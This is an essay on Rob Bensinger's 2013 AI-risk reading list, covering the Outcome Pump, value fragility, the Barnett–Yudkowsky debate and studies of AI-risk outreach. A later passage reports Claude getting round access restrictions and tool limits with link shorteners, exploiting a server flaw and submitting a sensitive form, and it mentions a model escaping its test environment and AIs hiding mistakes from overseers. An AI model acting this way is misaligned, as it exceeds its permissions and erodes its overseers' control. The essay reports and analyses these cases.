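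Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you use a wheelchair and can't reach her. The pump can't take instructions in English, so you use a photo to identify her and set the pump to make a reset less likely the further she is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button and avoids futures in which you press it, but a burning beam falls on you before you can press it. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

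You could go on adding conditions for a long time. You want your mother unhurt as well as alive, and you would rather a fireman rescued her than a giant purple monster. You would probably give up the family dog to save her, but Yudkowsky also asks whether you would give up a convicted murderer, two murderers, or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. He concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He means that even the shortest full description of what people value would be very long.

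A human rescuer can carry someone downstairs without caring about Bach, but the pump's score has to include even the value of Bach's music. The pump selects whichever future scores highest, by any physically possible route, and so may sacrifice anything the score leaves out. Yudkowsky exempts genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent", so his argument applies to systems that search widely and optimise strongly for a goal, and much less to those that do a limited job in a familiar way.

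People tend to overlook solutions too terrible for them to consider. Bensinger included "Anthropomorphic Optimism" to explain why we think things are more likely when we hope for them. In an example from the essay on wishes, some early biologists expected that selection for small populations would lead animals to restrain their breeding. When researchers enforced such selection in the laboratory, the animals turned to cannibalism, especially of young females.

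One way round the problem is to let an AI learn human values from examples. *Magical Categories*, which Yudkowsky posted in August 2008, criticises such a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted simple machines to learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Developers would then build more powerful machines that valued happiness as the simple ones had learned to recognise it. Yudkowsky said that such an AI would end up tiling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build recognition better than a human's, which would "certainly not be fooled" by the smiley faces.

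Yudkowsky answered that people reject a molecular smiley because of everything else they care about, not just because they recognise faces well. Photographs of happy and unhappy people don't include a molecular smiley, and a learner could draw the boundary of "happy" in many places that fit the photographs equally well. A powerful AI would then pursue whatever scored highest by its own boundary, and the result might look nothing like the photographs. Better recognition would help only if the developers knew which distinctions to train it on.

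Part III ends with Muehlhauser's "The AI Problem, with Solutions". Bensinger's questions for this text are how hard it is to give an AGI predictable values of any sort, and why the risk matters so much.

### Why the list ends with ethics

Part IV, a quarter of the list, is mainly there to prevent the subject from driving newcomers to nihilism or defeatism, though Bensinger gave no examples of this happening. But Part III could provoke that reaction. A reader who has just accepted that evolution shaped human values blindly, and that other minds could have quite different values, may decide that a galaxy of paperclips is no worse than a galaxy of people. Such a reader could accept every premise about AI and still see nothing to worry about.

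"Could Anything Be Right?" addresses this doubt by asking what we mean by "good", "valuable" or "moral". "Morality as Fixed Computation" returns to the design of AI. Bensinger asks whether it would be enough for an AGI to improve the fit between a person's preferences and the world. One problem is that an AI could do this by changing the person. If it made you want only lumps of iron, it could easily satisfy you completely. "Serious Stories" then considers what a true utopia would be like, which gives readers something to hope for.

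"Value is Fragile" is for people who expect that whatever replaces humanity will be interesting or beautiful in its own way. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), the list's summary, illustrates this fragility with an alien species that shares nearly all human values but is much harder to bore. The species might spend most of its computing power replaying one perfect experience for ever, changing only the colours of a few pixels. Such a future would contain plenty of pleasure, but most people would think it had lost nearly everything worthwhile.

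Bensinger ends with "The Gift We Give To Tomorrow" and asks whether explaining where our values come from explains them away or makes our goals less important.

### The Five Theses and two lemmas

Yudkowsky presented the theses as purely factual claims about AI:

1. *Intelligence explosion.* A sufficiently smart AI can quickly make large gains in intelligence and reinvest them, for instance by improving its own algorithms or by buying or stealing server time. It will reach very high levels of intelligence before it runs out of quick ways to improve.
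2. *Orthogonality.* The space of possible minds contains agents with almost any set of preferences, and these agents can have great computing power and pursue their preferences rationally.
3. *Convergent instrumental goals.* Most utility functions (rules that score outcomes by how desirable they are) give rise to some of the same intermediate goals, such as gaining matter and energy.
4. *Complexity of value.* Even an idealised version of human preferences has high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that the shortest computer program able to specify it is long. This remains true after people have reflected on their values and made them consistent.
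5. *Fragility of value.* A goal system that is 90% right doesn't give you 90% of the value. There are several dimensions of value for which losing just that one would remove almost all value from the future.

From these he drew two lemmas. He called the first *indirect normativity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term. If programmers give a self-improving AI a collection of goals that sound good, the outcome will be bad. An AI told to "make people happy" will turn their pleasure centres up to maximum. The programmers should instead have the AI work out what people would want if they knew everything it knew and understood their own thinking. If two projects both managed this, Yudkowsky thought, it wouldn't matter much if one project's researchers were 20% nicer.

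The other lemma is the *large bounded extra difficulty of Friendliness*. People can build a Friendly AI, but it takes a lot of extra work to get its goals right and even more to keep them unchanged through a billion rounds of self-modification. An intelligence explosion might begin with a much cruder AI, such as one that rewrites itself by a process like evolution and doesn't preserve its goals. Yudkowsky concluded that research had to start early and that a careful project would need some advantage over careless ones.

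The theses are weaker than the conclusion people often draw from them. Orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible, and Yudkowsky notes that it also allows for an AI that loves people and wouldn't want to break them up for their atoms. Under the complexity thesis, he says that a superintelligence with a *randomly generated* utility function would do nothing we think worthwhile. Nobody plans to generate one at random, so an argument for disaster also has to show that developers who are trying to produce good goals would fail.

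Fragility is supposed to supply part of that. Yudkowsky compares a nearly correct goal system to a phone number with nine of ten digits right, which won't connect you to someone who is 90% like the person you wanted. But phone numbers are unusual, because a wrong digit always ruins them. Boredom is a better example, though it doesn't show that most mistakes would be as harmful. Yudkowsky relied less on fragility in a later post, where he wrote that he wasn't asking for perfect human values, and that current techniques couldn't even get an AI not to kill literally everyone.

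### Knowing what people want and wanting it

An AI can understand what its makers want without having that as its goal. Bensinger made this argument in "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", an essay he posted on 6 September 2013, less than three weeks after the reading list. He was replying to Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who had argued that a machine unable to tell human pleasure from an endless dopamine drip would be too confused about the world to become powerful. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand people's wishes, perhaps better than they did themselves.

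Bensinger asked readers to distinguish the superintelligence from the "seed", the much simpler AI that people would write first. The seed's goals determine how it changes itself, and its programmers have to choose those goals before a superintelligence exists to consult. They can't avoid this choice by telling the seed to become Friendly once it is clever enough, because they would have to define "Friendly" in code, and any mistake in that code would carry over to every later version of the AI.

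Garfinkel pointed out that programmers no longer have to put everything into code. Machine learning can already produce behaviour that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces or flying helicopters, and he asked why human preferences should be different. In Lempel and colleagues' summary, he also objected that the classic arguments rely on vague concepts such as "optimisation power" and "goals", and on toy thought experiments that may not be strong evidence. That is a fair description of Bensinger's list. The Outcome Pump and the paperclip maximiser can expose a gap in someone's reasoning, but they don't show how likely a real AI is to go wrong in that way. Garfinkel still thought AI safety was among the best things to work on.

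Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) took the point about learning further. Barnett said MIRI's writers had expected two difficulties: specifying a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does, and getting an AI to maximise it. He thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, was well on the way to solving the first, because it gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said. Developers might soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function.

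Barnett cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, as evidence of what MIRI had expected. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first problem he identified was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

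Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered because developers would have to build all of it into the AI's goals, which is harder than getting the AI to predict it. He added a similar note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024. Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of thinking AIs wouldn't understand people. He claimed that a model people can openly question gives them something they can use, and that MIRI had expected this to be hard to get.

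Other commenters argued over how useful it would be. One said that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good would also be very short, and that nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Another called this a bad analogy, because a stranger would be slower than the AI and know little about the decision, while a language model could be part of the AI's own reasoning. A commenter who seems to be Bensinger, since he grouped himself with Yudkowsky and Soares, doubted that good language skills were a major advance on the problem and asked how, concretely, they would help.

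Barnett has the stronger historical argument. Bensinger's 2013 essay assumes that programmers must fix a seed AI's goals before it understands much about people. Developers of language models work in roughly the opposite order. They first train a model on a vast amount of human writing, and can then use its grasp of words like "helpful" and "honest" when they train it to behave well.

This doesn't settle whether the training gives a model the right goals. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett thought it more plausible that GPT-4's good behaviour generalises naturally than that the model only imitates ethics, though he accepted that smarter AIs might be harder to align. Another researcher asked how anyone could know that a model merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them, and nobody in the discussion had a good test. One commenter granted that current models care about people's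 preferences, but asked whether they would still care when they were more powerful, ran for a long time and pushed much harder towards their goals. The molecular smiley example still matters because a model may judge ordinary outcomes very well and yet misjudge the strange ones that a powerful optimiser would find.

There is now some evidence from models in use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude, the company's AI model. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, used link-shortening services to get round limits on its web-fetching tool, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government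 websites* (2026) reports that one model sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

The link-shortening cases are the most relevant. They are hard to explain as a failure to notice the limit, since the shortened links were a way round it. A model can evidently understand language very well and still treat a restriction as an obstacle. But these cases don't show that Claude wanted resources for their own sake, or that it would do something similar where lives were at stake. People with ordinary values also get round paywalls. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

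The incidents also fit Garfinkel's expectation that if AI improved gradually, people would see small failures before catastrophic ones and have time to respond. IANS says that Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. A commenter on Bensinger's 2013 essay had argued that such responses might not be enough, because a method of correcting an AI can work well until the AI can outwit the people using it, after which the AI has a reason to hide its mistakes.

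## Whether introductions like this persuaded people

Nobody seems to have measured how Bensinger's list affected its readers. The commenters on *Engaging First Introductions to AI Risk* were LessWrong regulars guessing how newcomers would react, and none mentions having tried the list on one. The best available evidence is indirect and comes from MIRI's attempts at outreach and from later experiments with other texts.

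### Objections from LessWrong readers

One commenter said the texts were above a high-school reading level, which would limit their audience. Bensinger replied that students who couldn't manage them would probably do better to start with general training in reasoning, since he expected people who read well to judge arguments well too. This fits the audience he had chosen, but it means he wasn't trying to reach most people.

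The same commenter doubted that an introduction should mention AI at all, because most people know little about computers and have picked up wrong ideas about AI from fiction, and "serious people" may tune out anything that sounds nerdy. The commenter suggested writing about a biological superintelligence instead, and had in mind a story in which genetically modified squid with satellite internet connections kill off humanity to protect fish stocks. Bensinger compared this to discussing asteroid risk without mentioning outer space. He thought readers would see the squid as creatures with rights and blame the scientists for tampering with nature. He wanted readers to conclude instead that people should take charge of the future, carefully.

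Bensinger thought the popular image of evil robots was useful, since people were already primed to fear AI and a writer only had to make that fear less anthropomorphic. This was risky for a list meant to discourage anthropomorphism, because a newcomer might keep picturing a film robot and read the essays as confirming that image.

The reader who worried about the essays on taste buds and the blue-minimising robot asked for commentary to link the texts. Bensinger had none ready, but said he would think about it and asked how others would explain the transitions to a newcomer. This was probably the most serious objection, because a question or two can't replace the posts that Yudkowsky's original readers had read first.

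When a reader asked how to help, Bensinger first suggested raising money, but admitted that asking for it well was hard. He suspected that something independent of LessWrong would work better than another series of posts. One of his ideas was a petition in which lots of smart people said AI risk was important.

### What MIRI learned from its own outreach

In April 2013, MIRI explained in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* why it was pulling back from outreach. MIRI said it wasn't clear that more outreach would achieve much, and that research centres at Oxford and Cambridge, which had prestige MIRI couldn't match, were taking up the work. It also decided not to invest much in explaining existing ideas, partly because Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence was forthcoming.

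In January 2014, Muehlhauser reviewed the past year's outreach for MIRI. He distinguished direct outreach, which presents the AI problem itself, from indirect outreach, which spreads other ideas that make the problem easier to accept. These ideas include careful reasoning and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

The direct efforts produced few visible results. Muehlhauser's own introduction, *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, sold 1,379 copies between April and November 2013. MIRI also gave talks at two universities, three technology companies and a conference on effective altruism, where he recalled audiences of 15 to 50 people. As far as he knew, only the conference talks had led to donations. Conversations about superintelligence at networking events seemed to have produced almost nothing.

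Indirect outreach seemed to work better. Yudkowsky was writing a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and MIRI had given schools, universities and companies more than 2,500 paperback copies of its first 17 chapters. Whenever Muehlhauser saw someone do something useful for MIRI for the first time, such as donating or doing research, he asked how they had become involved. The novel was the most common starting point, followed by the Sequences.

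He explained the difference by inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what a person already accepts and the conclusion. Someone asked to pay for a well already believes that clean water saves lives, but someone asked to support MIRI in 2013 had to accept that AGI was possible, that it could far exceed human ability, that it wouldn't be kind by default and that mathematical research could help. Muehlhauser said that in MIRI's early years, when Yudkowsky appealed directly to people interested in future technology, their replies to his basic arguments resembled free association. The novel and the Sequences attracted people who wanted to reason better, and these people were more likely to do something useful when they later heard the case about AI.

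This is plausible, but Muehlhauser's evidence for it is weak. He asked only people who had already helped, so he couldn't tell how many others had read the same things and done nothing, or been put off. Suppose 100,000 people read a novel and 50 of them help, while 1,000 people read an essay and 10 help. The novel would come up five times as often in his conversations, even though the essay would be 20 times as effective per reader. He did say MIRI was still gathering data that might overturn his conclusions.

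Bensinger's list doesn't fit clearly on either side of Muehlhauser's distinction. Most of its texts come from the Sequences, which had a good record by Muehlhauser's measure, but Bensinger used them to make a direct case about AI. People who came to MIRI through the Sequences had often chosen to read a long work about reasoning, and had time to get used to its ideas. Bensinger's list includes only a small part of that work, so we can't infer much about how his selection would do from the success of the whole.

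### The argument over a pamphlet

ColonelMustard, a LessWrong user, thought MIRI had given up on direct persuasion too early. *MIRI strategy*, a post by the user that appears to date from 2013, asked why MIRI had no non-technical document good enough to convince a management consultant who had never read LessWrong. ColonelMustard proposed that MIRI write one in plain English, send it to a few suitable readers, find out where it failed to convince them, perhaps compare two versions, and keep revising until it stopped improving. Everyone connected with MIRI should then share it. ColonelMustard had started taking AI risk seriously after about 20 minutes of conversation, and claimed to have convinced other people in under an hour.

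Muehlhauser answered, "Pamphlets work for wells in Africa. They don't work for MIRI's mission." He said MIRI had once tried a four-page pamphlet, and it had accomplished nothing. Someone pointed out that Muehlhauser himself had been convinced by a short paragraph from I. J. Good, the mathematician who first described an intelligence explosion. He agreed that some people could be convinced this way but thought they were rare. To illustrate, he guessed that it might take 1,000 pamphlets about wells to get five useful people, and 100,000 pamphlets about AI to get the same number.

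ColonelMustard replied that the failure of one pamphlet doesn't show that every pamphlet would fail, and asked to see it. That was a fair answer, particularly as Muehlhauser didn't describe its contents or say who received it. But they also had different measures of success. ColonelMustard counted people as persuaded once they began to worry and agreed to read more, while Muehlhauser wanted people who would go on to give money or do research. A pamphlet could easily lead many people to worry and read more but almost none to donate or do research.

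Other commenters cared more about who heard the argument. One, who described themselves as an AGI researcher, said that MIRI should convince the people who might build a dangerous AI, and that these people would need technical arguments. Another feared that a bright student might first hear of the danger from someone hostile to technology and dismiss it for that reason.

### Experiments with other introductions

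The closest thing to a test of Bensinger's approach came three years later, from a writer on his list. In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, Alexander (2016) used the last digit of people's birth dates to assign them one of five essays. Four were introductions to AI risk, including a draft of his own, and the fifth was an unrelated piece on whether we live in a simulation. Readers rated their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10 after reading, and about half also rated it beforehand, so he could measure the change.

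Concern rose by about half a point on average. People who had read any of the four introductions were significantly more concerned than those who had read the unrelated essay, but the differences between the introductions were small enough to be chance. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained. He also asked about separate steps in the argument:

| How likely is it that... (1 to 10) | Before | After |
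|---|---|---|
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

The scores were lowest for a rise to superintelligence within a year and for human-level AI this century. Bensinger's list has no text on when AGI might arrive. The low score for fast takeoff seems to support the reader who advised him to leave that topic until later.

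Alexander's participants were readers of his blog, not typical newcomers. Of these, 60% already knew the subject fairly well, and only about 2% had never heard of it. The 38% who knew a little moved by 0.8 points, which was not clearly more than everyone else. A commenter suspected that some people had raised their scores out of politeness to a writer they liked. By another commenter's count, 3,627 people took the first survey and only 2,347 took the second, so the result after a month leaves out more than a third of the original participants.

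One woman commented that she had given up on an essay by Lyle Cantor because he assumed she would expect a paperclip maximiser to realise that paperclips were a stupid goal. She had grown up on science fiction and didn't expect this, so she felt patronised. Cantor replied that he had raised the objection because he thought most people would have it. Several of Bensinger's questions could put readers off in the same way, because they also assume what the reader thinks.

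Specialists may need a different kind of introduction. In a pilot study, about 28 machine learning researchers read or watched eight introductions and rated them. They preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers, and their complaints included too much philosophy, speculation and fear, and too little empirical evidence. They would probably have disliked Bensinger's list, which is mostly philosophy and thought experiments. But the pilot measured what they liked, agreed with and found informative. Some of the pieces they liked best contained less about extinction, so an introduction might please experts partly by leaving out the claim they find hardest to accept.

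Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether short readings could change AI experts' minds. He surveyed 111 experts and randomly gave each one of four readings, one of which was a news article that didn't mention AGI. Concern seemed to rise slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 per reading, so Field could have detected only a large effect. He had emailed 1,090 people, and those who replied may have been unusually interested.

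Field's results suggest that an introduction for experts might start with instrumental convergence, the argument of Bensinger's eleventh text, "Basic AI Drives". Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and people who knew it better were a little less likely to think that others exaggerated the risks. Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, though it could equally be that worried people read more about the subject. The results also show that 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, a doubt that Bensinger's list doesn't address.

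### Experiments on the public

The largest shift among newcomers followed a talk. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, by then MIRI's president, spoke for about 13 minutes, and Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

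This fits the idea that introductions work best on people who haven't heard the arguments before. But everyone had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they answered right after hearing one of its authors speak. There was no comparison group or follow-up, and fifteen newcomers is a very small sample.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested something close to Bensinger's first aim. They gave people in the United States articles about language models or recommendation systems, in versions that did or didn't describe the systems in human terms. The wording made little or no difference to most of the opinions they measured. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety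 testing, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI, which is the worry Bensinger's texts are about. Articles about AI's dangers can evidently make people more negative about AI in general without clearly convincing them of the argument for AI risk.

These readers also described a chatbot in more human terms afterwards. Bensinger had hoped to use people's fear of AI while correcting their misconceptions about it, and this result suggests that frightening texts can make those misconceptions worse. We can't tell from this whether his own texts would have the same effect, because he chose them to discourage readers from thinking of AI in human terms.

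If the aim is to get large numbers of people to act, extinction may be a poor place to start. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement, much like the petition Bensinger had imagined, in which hundreds of researchers and industry leaders called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It got a lot of attention, but the same study found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low.

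Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) also supports starting with familiar problems. In focus groups held in July and August 2026, the story that won support for safety rules began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children. It then moved to recent incidents, including an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and only then to future catastrophe. Bensinger began with the nature of intelligence and left AI risk for the second half. His order may suit people who enjoy philosophy, but they must read nine texts before they learn what the danger is.

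Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that talk of extinction doesn't distract people from the harms AI already does, contrary to some critics' worries.

In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of respondents reported more concern after an average of three minutes with educational material. But the pilot relied on people's own reports of whether they had changed their minds, and they may have said so because they could tell what the researcher hoped to hear. Alexander's comparison with an unrelated essay is a better test, and it found a much smaller effect.

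### Later introductions

In 2025 MIRI published *The Problem*, a single continuous document much closer to what ColonelMustard had asked for. MIRI put it on its website in February and on LessWrong in August. In its newsletter, MIRI called it the "new go-to explainer" for newcomers, at least until *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out.

*The Problem* answers several of the questions for which Bensinger had wanted better texts. It opens by stating that MIRI wouldn't rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. It explains why an AI would resist changes to its goals. It also provides the links between ideas that readers had found lacking in the list. In 2013, a newcomer had to work out why an essay about taste buds belonged in an introduction to AI. *The Problem* uses the same example and immediately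 explains that training, like evolution, may produce a mind that wants something other than what the process selected for.

The main fear has also changed. The Outcome Pump was dangerous because the user's wish left things out. MIRI now considers it "the more fundamental issue" that developers are a long way from knowing how to give a superintelligence any particular goal, even an incomplete one. The argument therefore depends less on the complexity of human values, and so less on whether language models have learned them.

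MIRI could also use evidence that didn't exist in 2013. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of how to play Go well and could beat any human after three days of training. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model with secret instructions that it did not reveal during tests. These examples are better evidence than parables of what AI systems can do, though neither shows that a superintelligence would kill everyone. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't act soon, an estimate still based mainly on argument.

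*The Problem* quotes well-known scientists at length, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. This might reassure people who think the subject is science fiction, and the machine learning researchers in the pilot did want to hear from their peers. But the woman who gave up on Cantor's essay had also complained that it relied on important people's opinions, because an outsider can't tell whether the writer has picked only those who agree. It would help if *The Problem* gave more space to experts who disagree. One commenter on the LessWrong version wanted a clearer account of why some reasonable people are more optimistic. The commenter also thought the argument relied on a very fast takeoff, much as a reader of Bensinger's list had in 2013.

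MIRI also asks for much more than Bensinger did. It wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence and, as a first step, an "off switch", meaning the monitoring and agreements governments would need to shut down advanced AI projects. *The Problem* has nothing like Bensinger's last five texts on ethics, so it gives readers who despair a policy to support but little help coping.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, kept the reading-list format in *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment*, first published in May 2025. It summarises each work and sometimes criticises it. For example, it thinks events are unlikely to move as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Scott Alexander helped write. The list includes a case for expecting AGI to take decades, a debate about the speed of progress, and an optimistic essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Nothing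 on it is by Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser. It does include Holden Karnofsky, for a series on why this may be the most important century in history. Bensinger had left out Karnofsky's criticism of MIRI.

A newcomer would get a much better idea of the disagreements from this list than from Bensinger's. But several of its works are very long, and a person who only wants to know why anyone worries about AI may not finish even one. Bensinger's selections can be read in an evening or two, which may still be their main advantage.
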